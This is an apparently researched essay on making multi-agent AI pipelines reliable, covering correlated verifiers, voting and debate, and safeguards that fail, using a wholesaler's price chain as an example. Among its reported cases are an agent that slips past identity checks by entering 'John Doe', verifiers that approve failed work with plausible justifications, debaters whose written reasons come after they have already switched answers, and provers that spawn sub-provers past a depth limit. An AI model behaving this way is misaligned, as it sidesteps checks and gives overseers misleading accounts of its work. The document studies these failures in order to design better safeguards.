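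Some agents recovered without an extra route by trying again. In tasks on a shop's administration website, the worker looked up information in a loop. In 110 runs of one model, a tool's reply went missing and there was no second route. The worker later received another reply with the table it needed in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without such a reply all failed. If evidence was lost after the loop ended, runs in these workflows always failed, because the worker could no longer look anything up. Perrow counts the ability to wait and repeat a step as a mark of loose coupling.

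Slowing a link is not always safe. In the same study, adding a fixed network delay made the message arrive late in 58.3 percent of the tests and time out in the other 41.7 percent. In the main experiment, 73.4 percent of runs with a timed-out message failed. A delay gives people or programs time to react only if the receiving agent can wait, and otherwise it introduces another fault.

Late messages are easier to notice than incomplete ones. A failure is silent if the workflow carries on without any sign of trouble. Among the failed runs with complete records, none of those with a missed deadline were silent, but 76.2 percent of the failures caused by incomplete messages were. In one example, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but it was still readable and the verifier accepted it. For the wholesaler, a notice that fails to arrive may therefore be less dangerous than one that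 arrives without its second page.

### More links, more interactions

Splitting a task among agents creates interfaces, where one agent's work has to make sense to another. The out-of-date notice caused trouble in the price chain because two agents held different versions of it, a mismatch that could not have occurred with a single agent working from one copy.

Kim and colleagues counted such problems separately, in a category called coordination failure that includes misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and agents that disagree about the current state of the work. The rate was zero for the independent agents, 1.8 percent for the star, 3.2 percent for the mesh and 12.4 percent for the hybrid. But the independent agents left out information they needed more often, at a rate of 24.1 percent compared with 8.3 percent for the star.

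The hybrid's direct links gave the agents alternatives to the orchestrator, which should loosen the coupling. They also gave the agents more ways to affect each other, which makes the system more complex. The hybrid averaged 44.3 turns per run, compared with 27.7 for the star and 7.2 for a single agent, yet it succeeded slightly less often than either. On Perrow's chart, the extra links might move a system both down towards loose coupling and right towards complexity. The theory has no way to weigh one change against the other, so a designer can't use it to decide whether the links are worthwhile.

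A star layout has few links and a filter at the centre, but every agent depends on the orchestrator. Huang and colleagues found that faults did modestly more harm in agents that assigned work than in agents that carried it out. In one simulated software company, the system solved 26.8 percent of the programming problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager. In a two-agent system, it solved 29.3 percent when the agent following instructions was faulty and 25.3 percent when the agent giving them was.

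The best change for the wholesaler may be to remove an interface rather than rearrange the links. If one agent both read the notice and updated the table, the two steps could not work from different versions. The checking agent should stay separate, with its own link to the inbox so that it always opens the latest notice. The company would then have four agents and one more link to the source. This would prevent the accident with the out-of-date copy, but a supplier's uncorrected typing error would still reach both agents.

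## When do extra verifiers and votes catch faults?

To catch a supplier's typing error, the wholesaler could add a second checking agent or let several agents vote. How much this would help depends mostly on whether the agents make mistakes on the same notices.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose three verifiers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

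Now suppose a quarter of each verifier's misses have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous phrase that misleads every model. That cause alone lets 5 percent of all faults past all three verifiers, which is called a common-mode failure. Each verifier also misses about 15.8 percent of the remaining faults for reasons of its own, and the faults that all three miss this way add another 0.4 percent. The joint miss rate is then about 5.4 percent, nearly seven times the earlier rate. Adding more verifiers of the same kind could never bring it below 5 percent.

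Extra verifiers also reject good work. If each rejects 10 percent of good changes and any objection blocks a change, three independent verifiers block 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, of good changes. The table applies these rates to 1,000 price changes, of which 50 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Wrong prices let through | Correct prices blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10 | 95 |
| Three independent verifiers, any objection blocks | 0.4 | 257 |
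| The same, but a quarter of misses have a shared cause | 2.7 | 257 |
| Three independent verifiers, two objections needed | 5.2 | 27 |

If the verifiers make mistakes independently, a majority vote catches more wrong prices than a single verifier and rejects fewer good ones. If one objection is enough to block a price, the company catches even more wrong prices, but employees have to sort through hundreds of good ones. They would have fewer to sort through if the verifiers tended to reject the same good prices.

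False alarms also add up when one verifier checks an agent repeatedly. If it wrongly objects to 2 percent of good steps, it will object at least once in about half of all good 33-step runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) limits this by finding the most suspicious score in each past successful run and setting the alarm threshold high enough that few of those runs would have triggered it. This works only if new runs resemble the old ones.

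Verifiers can also share causes of error to varying degrees. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each wrong answer as having its own probability of passing a check. The wrong answers that pass the first check tend to be those with a higher probability of passing, so each further check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In Han's example, half of the original answers are wrong, a check passes 30 percent of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Among the answers that pass five checks, 4.7 percent are wrong. If the verdicts were independent, the figure would be 0.24 percent.

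Han calculated these figures from assumed rates and did not measure them in a working pipeline. Under the same formula, if a tenth of the wrong answers in this example contain errors that the verifier never catches, at least about 9 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks the designer adds.

### Different models or different evidence?

Two verifiers can share a weakness because they run on the same model or because they read the same data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these two causes in a simulation. Agents proposed changes to software systems, such as restarting a failed job or altering someone's access rights. The researchers wrote 48 task templates, made ten versions of each and ran every version under six conditions, giving 2,880 scenarios. One condition had no faults, and the others had faults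 such as out-of-date data or partial updates. A proposal was unsafe if the change had already taken effect or if its preconditions no longer held, for example because someone had withdrawn an approval.

Each proposal needed approval from two verifiers. The first always read data from the same upstream source as the agent that made the proposal. The second used either the same model or a different one, and read either that data or a separately maintained copy. The table shows how many of the 849 unsafe proposals in the final test both approved.

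| | Same evidence source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing only the data source cut wrongful approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing only the model cut them by 11.3. The source mattered most when the shared data was out of date. Two different models that both read the outdated data approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals, compared with 7.3 percent when one of them read the independent copy. When every source was out of date, different models with separate sources still approved 41.4 percent.

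The verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were small models running on a laptop, with about four billion parameters each. Their individual verdicts were right only 54 to 69 percent of the time. With the independent source, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.1 to 68.7 percent. Phi did not become more accurate, because although it approved fewer unsafe proposals, it also rejected 62.8 percent of the safe ones, up from 31.4 percent. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from Phi rejecting more of both safe and unsafe proposals.

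When the researchers replaced the language models with simple rules whose errors were independent by design, the results were similar: 65.9 percent wrongful approvals with shared evidence and 22.8 percent with an independent source. This is good evidence that the data caused most of the difference. But the researchers also chose how often the shared source would be out of date, so a company whose data is rarely out of date should expect a smaller benefit from an independent source.

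The result did not carry over to another kind of task. Zheng and colleagues tested 240 questions about financial documents, using tables they had deliberately corrupted. Phi rejected every answer. Qwen approved 17 percent of the unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20 percent when it read the correct one. The independent source therefore did not help Qwen, and a better source can help only a verifier that interprets the evidence correctly.

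Giving better evidence to the agent that made the proposal was a poor substitute for a separate check. When agents reconsidered 192 unsafe proposals after seeing the independent data, 69.8 percent of the proposals were still unsafe. Independent evidence can also go out of date before it is used, and in the study's live test, verifiers could not catch changes made after their last check.

A program that combines agents' reports can also count repetition as support, as many of the models in *LaunderBench* did. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares three analysts who predict a bankruptcy from separate evidence (audited accounts, bank payments and interviews with suppliers) with three who all rely on one credit report. The two groups could write identical predictions, so a program that receives only the predictions cannot always tell them apart. In Bara's experiments, language models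 extracted estimates from invented documents, and a program combined the estimates as if they were independent. The program's stated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 estimates from the same source, because the range had become much too narrow. The problem went away when the estimates came from enough separate sources.

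### Reading the result back

A pipeline can get new evidence from its own work by reading back what an agent has written. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, studied this in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. When Leni edits a spreadsheet, a large model writes the formulas and saves the file. The office program LibreOffice then recalculates everything. Separate code reads the resulting values, and a small model trained to check them compares them with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, the large model tries to fix it. The large model can't see such errors while it writes because its editing tool doesn't calculate formulas.

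Leni completed 91.25 percent of 400 spreadsheet tasks, against 80.25 percent for the large model alone. Only 1.5 of those 11 points came from the read-back loop. The other 9.5 came from better instructions and the rest of the software around the model. The verifier flagged 8 of the 40 faulty spreadsheets it saw and none of the 357 correct ones. The large model repaired 6 of the 8.

The recalculation was exact, but a model still had to decide whether the numbers were what the user wanted, and it missed 32 errors. Dastidar has not yet classified the missed errors, so it is unclear whether better comparison or better recalculation would catch more of them.

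When the large model checked its own spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes this to the small verifier's independence and specialised training, but the test can't separate the two. Separating them would require testing another large model that had neither written the spreadsheet nor received the training. The comparison also used only one run. Leni's maker conducted the whole study, and the 80.25 percent figure comes from a public leaderboard, not a matched run.

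Under Dastidar's formula, such a loop is worth having when its gain exceeds its loss. The gain is the share of steps that are wrong, times the chance of catching an error, times the chance of fixing it. The loss is the share of steps that are right, times the chance of a false alarm, times the chance that the needless repair breaks something. If 5 percent of steps are wrong and the loop catches 20 percent of those and fixes three quarters of what it catches, the gain is 0.75 percentage points. If it also raises false alarms on 2 percent of the correct steps and half of the needless repairs break something, the loss is 0.95 points, so the loop does more harm than good. Leni's verifier caught few errors but was useful because it almost never raised a false alarm.

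### Verifiers that agree too readily

Recalculating spreadsheet values is an easy way to check them, but many tasks have no such test. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, used models as verifiers to judge whether agents had succeeded in about 1,300 recorded attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers. The verifiers saw each task, the screenshots and the agent's actions.

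Most models approved attempts too readily. They recognised 80 to 96 percent of the successful attempts but detected between 34 percent (Gemini 2.5 Lite) and 78 percent (GPT-5) of the failures. The researchers call this agreement bias. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest product in a category might take the first search result without comparing prices. A verifier would often approve this and write a plausible justification.

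Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same model hardly helped, raising the detection of failures on the web tasks from 47 to 48 percent. A single verdict on a failed attempt was right only about 48 percent of the time, and voting can't correct a verifier that is wrong more often than right. The bias also persisted when the verifier and the agent came from different model families. Stronger verifiers did better, but failures by stronger agents were harder to detect, so using newer models for both may not solve the problem.

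Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the order of work. The verifier first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good attempt would involve before it sees what the agent did. With this change, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 76 percent of failures, up from 55, but recognized 88 percent of successes, down from 94. When a verifier supervised an agent during the web tasks, the ordinary version raised the completion rate from 45 to 46 percent, and the two-step version raised it to 54. The wholesaler could do something similar by having the checking agent extract the price from the notice before it sees the price table.

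Using a different model as the verifier does help with some kinds of work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate a solver's answers would be if it kept trying until a verifier accepted one, compared with its first attempts. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and usually largest when the verifier came from another model family. It shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

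The largest gains came on mathematical and logical problems, where a verifier can test the answer against the problem itself. The web tasks had no such test, which may be why changing the model family helped less there.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Researchers often estimate the independence of a panel with an effective number of votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

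k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

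The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

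The correct answer in this test was the one that most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the sentences. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that a minority of people also chose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same models chose the better of two responses, so disputed sentences probably don't fully explain the shared errors.

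*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used three more recent models as judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes.

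Adding weaker models made a panel more independent. Six leading models, the three above and three versions of Gemini, were worth 1.9 votes, and their majority vote was right 90.0 percent of the time. Adding five small open models raised these figures to 3.8 votes and 91.5 percent. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3 percent, though worth only 1.4 votes. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of independent but poor judges can have a higher number and still be less accurate than a few good judges that make the same mistakes.

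Shared errors also distort the grades that models give each other. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found that the models often choose the same wrong answer. When the researchers used some of the models to grade the rest, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an outside signal may be valuable on closely split votes even if it barely changes the panel's average correlation. It cites a system that runs a logic-solving program only when its five models split three to two. This takes less computation than running the program every time, but it can't help when all five models make the same mistake.

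### Voting and debate

In a vote, agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. In a debate, they read each other's answers and can revise their own before the final count. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two methods using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions.

| Model | Single agent | Best average for debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
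| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

So on average, a vote alone gave most of the benefit of a debate, but the results varied by problem set. Qwen's entire advantage from voting came from arithmetic and school mathematics problems. On the other five sets, the debate format with the best average did as well as voting or slightly better.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a running tally of answers. Suppose every agent's tally is six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. In the next round, the agents add the answers they hear to their tallies. On average, 60 percent of those answers are right, so debate leaves the expected share of right answers at 60 percent, although some groups drift towards the right answer and others away from it.

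The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote if at least one agent produces an answer that points strongly to the truth and the others update on it. Which theory fits probably depends on whether the agents can recognise a right answer, as they often can with a puzzle but not with a supplier's price.

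Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of extra time to think. For each of three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, three copies either debated or reconsidered their own answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points depending on the model.

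Longer debates removed almost all of the agents' independence. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if they had worked alone. When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73 to 83 percent of the time.

The agents' written reasons were a poor guide to why they switched answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to switch, right after they had read the other agents' messages and before they had written any reasoning. In 49 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave the answer it would later argue for. A debate transcript may therefore show three careful arguments for a conclusion that two of the agents largely took from the third.

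A wrong majority is also hard to overturn. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. When the majority was wrong, the result depended much more on the strength of the model.

Assigning opposing roles to copies of one model changes what they discuss, but may not make the result more accurate. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) had one agent defend research claims, another attack them and a third decide. The agents marked 22.0 percent of claims as contested, compared with 15.4 percent in an ordinary debate. In an automatic check, 21.7 percent of the claims they accepted lacked support in the literature, compared with 25.9 percent for a single model that criticised its own work. With only 40 hypotheses, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Eze did not test debaters that ran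 on different models.

Debate has a clearer advantage when it brings in information the judge lacks. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites experiments in which debaters could read an article the judge could not see, and the judge did better after hearing them than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information.

### Matching the check to the fault

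An extra check helps most when it brings new evidence, applies an external test, or tends to fail in different cases from the existing checks. The wholesaler could choose from several such checks.

| Extra check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads the stored notice | Another attempt with the same strengths and weaknesses | Anything the model consistently misreads |
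| Another company's model rereads the stored notice | A partly different pattern of mistakes | An ambiguity that misleads both models, or an out-of-date copy |
| The checking agent opens the latest notice in the inbox | Newer evidence | A supplier's typing error |
| A program reads the price table back | An exact test of what the agents wrote | A misread price that an agent copied correctly |
| A program looks up the price in the supplier's ordering system | A second source | An error in both of the supplier's records |

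Reading the table back takes almost no time and should cause few false alarms, so the company could do it for every change. Looking up the price in the supplier's system takes longer, and some suppliers may not have such a system. The company could reserve lookups for large price changes and send an employee any that it still can't confirm. This would miss small, plausible errors, which only a lookup on every change would reveal.

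The lookup also helps only if the two prices have separate origins. If the supplier fills both its notices and its ordering system from one spreadsheet, a typing error there will appear in both places, so the prices will match and the lookup will miss the error. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every tool attach the origin and time of its data to each result, and that a pipeline treat checks that share an origin as a single check. The wholesaler can do this for its own systems, but it would have to ask the supplier where the notices come from.

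## Can verifiers and other safeguards cause failures of their own?

Every check the wholesaler adds is another part that can break and affect the others. Perrow warned that such precautions may create new kinds of accidents. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

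Dulac and colleagues find this argument compelling but object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design, often without making the system more complex. If the wholesaler's updating agent has no access to the email system, it doesn't need a verifier to stop it from emailing customers.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

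After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan describes three ways this can happen: common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

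An extra part can introduce a common-mode error. Sagan imagines a jet on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy all the other engines. Let p be the small chance that any one engine fails during a flight. With one engine, the chance of a crash is p. With two, it is about 0.8p, because either engine's failure may destroy the other. With three, it rises to about 1.2p, which is worse than with only one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

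A verifier that misses the same errors as the other agents adds little protection, but one that can damage the system makes it less safe. If the wholesaler lets a second checking agent correct the price table, that agent can also corrupt it. An agent that can only read the table and return a verdict can't corrupt it, although it can still delay the work.

Guards, unlike spare engines, know about each other, so each may make less effort because they expect the others to do the job. This is called social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The apparent cause was a set of switches installed upside down, which reviews by more than 100 people had missed.

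Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for something similar in language models. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a system log, and the prompt always included a wrong guess. In some runs, the prompt also said that one or more named AI auditors would check the work. Announcing one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 percent.

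Prompts that mentioned two or more auditors also said that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong code. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 23 percent on one set of texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 59 percent at worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was unaffected. This looks more like conformity than shirking, since a false consensus often had a large effect, while the prospect of a check usually had little. The experiment can't show that two auditors are worse than one, because the single auditor never endorsed the wrong code. The auditors also existed only in the prompt. Still, a designer can easily avoid the problem by not telling an agent what the other verifiers concluded.

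Overcompensation means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets at first wanted to postpone the launch, because cold weather might keep a rubber ring from sealing a joint. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring behind it. The cold disabled both rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to procedures under which NASA had come to accept risks unless someone could prove they were extreme.

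The people in charge of an agent pipeline are the ones who would overcompensate. Suppose the wholesaler adds a verifier that catches 80 percent of wrong prices, and then feels safe enough to handle five times as many notices. If the share of notices with a wrong price stays the same, as many wrong prices will reach the shop as before.

Norman adds that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated shop that did something similar. A customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give identifying details, so the agent entered the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted these details, and the agent completed the task.

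### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied to Sagan in the same journal issue with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards are not like spare machine parts and added other concerns, such as overtired guards and hurried background checks. But he argued that these points show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that fewer guards are safer.

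A larger guard force can also improve security in some ways. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. It could also have two people present at every critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

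Bunn also showed how much the result depends on the assumed strength of shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
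|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Depending on which of these curves is correct, a force of six guards is either useless or almost perfect, and nobody had the data to decide between them. Bunn recommended collecting it from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. With common-mode errors, represented by infiltrators among the guards, security fell as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan explains that infiltration grew because guards were added without more capacity to supervise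 them. The simulation uses assumed numbers, so it shows what Sagan's ideas imply but can't confirm them.

Agents are much easier to test than guards. The wholesaler can run last month's notices with and without an extra verifier and compare the results, but this may miss a fault that appears only when the verifier stops working.

### A panel that could not approve anything

Such a fault appeared in an experiment from October 2026. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of agents that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what share of the messages exchanged by two people an opponent can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians had shown that the answer lies between three fifths and two thirds.

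The system worked as follows:

1. A prover agent wrote an attempted proof.
2. A coordinating agent decided whether the attempt claimed to be complete, but not whether it was correct.
3. If it did, three verifiers running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the attempt.
4. The harness recorded each verdict as approved or not approved. If a verifier crashed, ran out of turns or returned something unreadable, the harness recorded "not approved".
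5. The attempt succeeded only if all three verifiers approved it. Otherwise, the harness sent their reasons back to the prover.

The fourth step kept a technical error from letting an unchecked proof pass. The fifth kept one lenient verifier from approving a bad proof on its own. Each rule was cautious, but together they let a broken verifier block every proof.

In three runs, which lasted 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve attempts reached the verifiers. The Claude verifier gave no verdict on ten of them. In eight cases the harness found no readable output, and in the other two it received a technical error from the model's interface. Those ten attempts could not be approved, however good the proof. For each missing verdict, the harness stored the same value as for a real rejection. The runs finished normally, and nobody received a warning. Xu and colleagues suspect that the harness could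 not parse Claude's long answers but have not confirmed the cause.

The fault probably did no harm this time. The GPT verifier rejected all twelve attempts, so a working Claude verifier would not have changed any result. The rejections also made the fault hard to notice, because nobody expects many approvals while the problem is unsolved.

The panel was also useful. In three cases, the Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution and the GPT verifier rejected it. Gemini's reviews were emphatic, and one called the proof "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution to an open problem three times.

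The protection came from the disagreement and did not require unanimity. Requiring two approvals out of three would also have blocked all three claims, while still allowing approval when Claude failed. No expert has checked the rejected proofs. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether a second opinion from Gemini would have caught the same errors, so the benefit may not depend on using a different model.

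The reviews caused another problem when the system saved useful statements from them in a library that all the provers shared. Of the 93 statements added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One review corrected a calculation in a failed proof, and the library stored the correction as an established result without the argument it refuted. The 24 statements were not necessarily all false, but later provers could not tell what the reviewer had meant by them.

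A third safeguard, which was supposed to stop provers from starting further provers beyond a depth of five, also failed without any warning. The limit held when the provers ran on GPT, but provers running on Claude reached a depth of eight and those running on Gemini reached 108.

### An answer that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues found another hidden failure in their 95 failed runs. It occurred in some runs by Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator, a web-browsing agent and three other agents. The model provider's content filter rejected a routine request from the orchestrator to its model, and the orchestrator stopped. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

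To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues ran a simple text search on all 184 runs in the larger collection, so the counts don't depend on Claude's annotations. The filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 percent), and 25 of these ended with an answer from the harness. None of the other 126 runs had the problem.

All 58 runs were failures, so 45 percent is not the rate at which the filter stops Magentic-One in general. The runs that Claude annotated usually also contained an earlier mistake by an agent, and some might have failed even without the filter. The invented ending misled the people who labelled the runs. In 21 of the 25, they blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent. A developer who trusted those labels might try to improve an agent that had not caused the run to stop.

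### Cautious rules that combine badly

Sah and colleagues found almost the reverse of the proof-search problem in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A verifier checked each action before it took effect, and the agent could revise a rejected action. To prevent endless loops, the harness allowed three attempts per turn and then accepted the third, even if the verifier had rejected it.

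This happened in 28 conversations, fewer than 1.5 percent of those with a verifier, and the agents completed the task in only one of them. The verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections, so more attempts probably would not have helped. The agents ran on small open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and stronger models might recover more often.

| System | One rule | Another rule | Result |
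|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | A missing verdict counts as a refusal | All three verifiers must approve | One broken verifier blocks every proof |
| Magentic-One | The filter rejects a suspect request | The harness ends the run with an answer | The answer comes from no agent |
| Customer service | The verifier rejects a forbidden action | The harness accepts the third attempt | The forbidden action goes ahead |

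Each rule has a sensible purpose, although Wang and colleagues don't explain why Magentic-One's harness supplied an answer. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general problem as feature interaction, in which "independently safe features conflict" and create hidden hazards. This is very close to Perrow's interactive complexity. The AWS outage had a similar cause. A routine clean-up deleted a plan that another program had just put back into use.

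The proof-search fault was hidden and complex, but it did little harm because the system was loosely coupled. An attempt could wait, and no verdict took effect outside the experiment. The system belongs near the university on Perrow's chart. In the price chain, the same two rules could keep a supplier's price increase from reaching the shop while customers went on ordering at the old price.

Safeguards can also add to the harm from ordinary errors. In the customer service experiment, agents completed 21.3 percent of tasks when nothing interrupted them, 18.7 percent when the verifier rejected an action and 13.1 percent when a tool returned an error. When both happened, they completed 7.7 percent. Some of this drop may come from harder tasks, which probably produce more rejections and more errors.

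### Keeping safeguards from causing failures

Xu and colleagues suggest recording an abstention separately from a rejection. A harness would then have three possible outcomes: approved, rejected and no verdict. A missing verdict would still keep a price out of the shop, but the harness would report an error and run the verifier again.

Even rare errors can block many good changes if every missing verdict counts as a refusal. If three verifiers each independently fail to answer 5 percent of the time, technical errors alone block about 14 percent of good changes. One retry would cut this to less than 1 percent, provided the second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. Retrying would probably not have rescued the proof search, where the Claude verifier failed ten times out of twelve, so someone also has to receive the error report.

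That requires monitoring the verifiers themselves. The wholesaler could count how often each verifier approves, rejects and fails to answer, and alert an employee when the pattern changes. It could also send the checking agent two test changes each morning, one right and one wrong. In the proof search, a textbook theorem with a sound proof would probably have been rejected, revealing the fault. The monitor adds another part to the system, but if it can only read records and send alerts, it has few ways to disrupt the work.

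Some safeguards can be simpler than a language model. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any customer identifier the agent did not receive during the session, which should have prevented the John Doe fault. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* likewise recommends fixed rules when even a rare failure is unacceptable. Such rules are easier to understand than a model's verdicts, but they can still cause failures, as two simple rules did in the proof-search fault.

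Designers therefore need to test safeguards in combination, including when one fails. Five safeguards form ten pairs. If each safeguard can approve, reject or fail to answer, each pair has nine combinations, so testing every pair takes 90 cases. A computer could probably run them overnight with the shop disconnected. These tests cover only the safeguards and conditions that someone thought to include, so they can't rule out every unexpected failure.

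The wholesaler's rule against price changes of more than 30 percent shows what such a test might find. A new product has no earlier price to compare against, so the rule lets a box of glasses into the shop at $3. The supplier then corrects the price to $36, a rise of 1,100 percent, so the rule holds the correction for review while the shop goes on selling at $3. To prevent this, the company could suspend sales of any product whose price is under review.

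## Do sandboxes and rollback stop a fault from spreading?

Some wrong prices will get past every check, so the wholesaler also needs ways to limit the damage. It can delay changes, restore an earlier state, or make up for effects it can't reverse. All three loosen the coupling between a fault and its consequences, but the first two work only on systems the wholesaler controls.

### Delaying, restoring and compensating

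A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, where agents can act without affecting the real one. The wholesaler's sandbox could contain a trial price table, a trial web shop and a folder that collects outgoing emails. If the reading agent drops a digit, the $3 box appears only in the trial shop, and the company has until the release to find the error. This helps only if someone or something checks the trial shop before then, and a small, plausible error could still go unnoticed.

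A snapshot is a stored copy of a system's state, and rollback returns the system to it. Suppose the company has no sandbox and the $3 price goes live at 9:00. At 9:30, an employee restores the table from an 8:59 snapshot, and the shop shows the old price a minute later. But the restore also removes any correct changes made since 8:59. The snapshot must survive the fault, so it should be on a different volume from the data. PocketOS's recent backups were on the same volume as its data.

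By 9:30, the email agent has written to 400 customers, and 15 of them have ordered glasses. Restoring the table doesn't undo the emails or the orders. The company can only compensate, which means taking new actions to offset the old ones. It can send a correction and then either cancel the orders or fill them at a loss.

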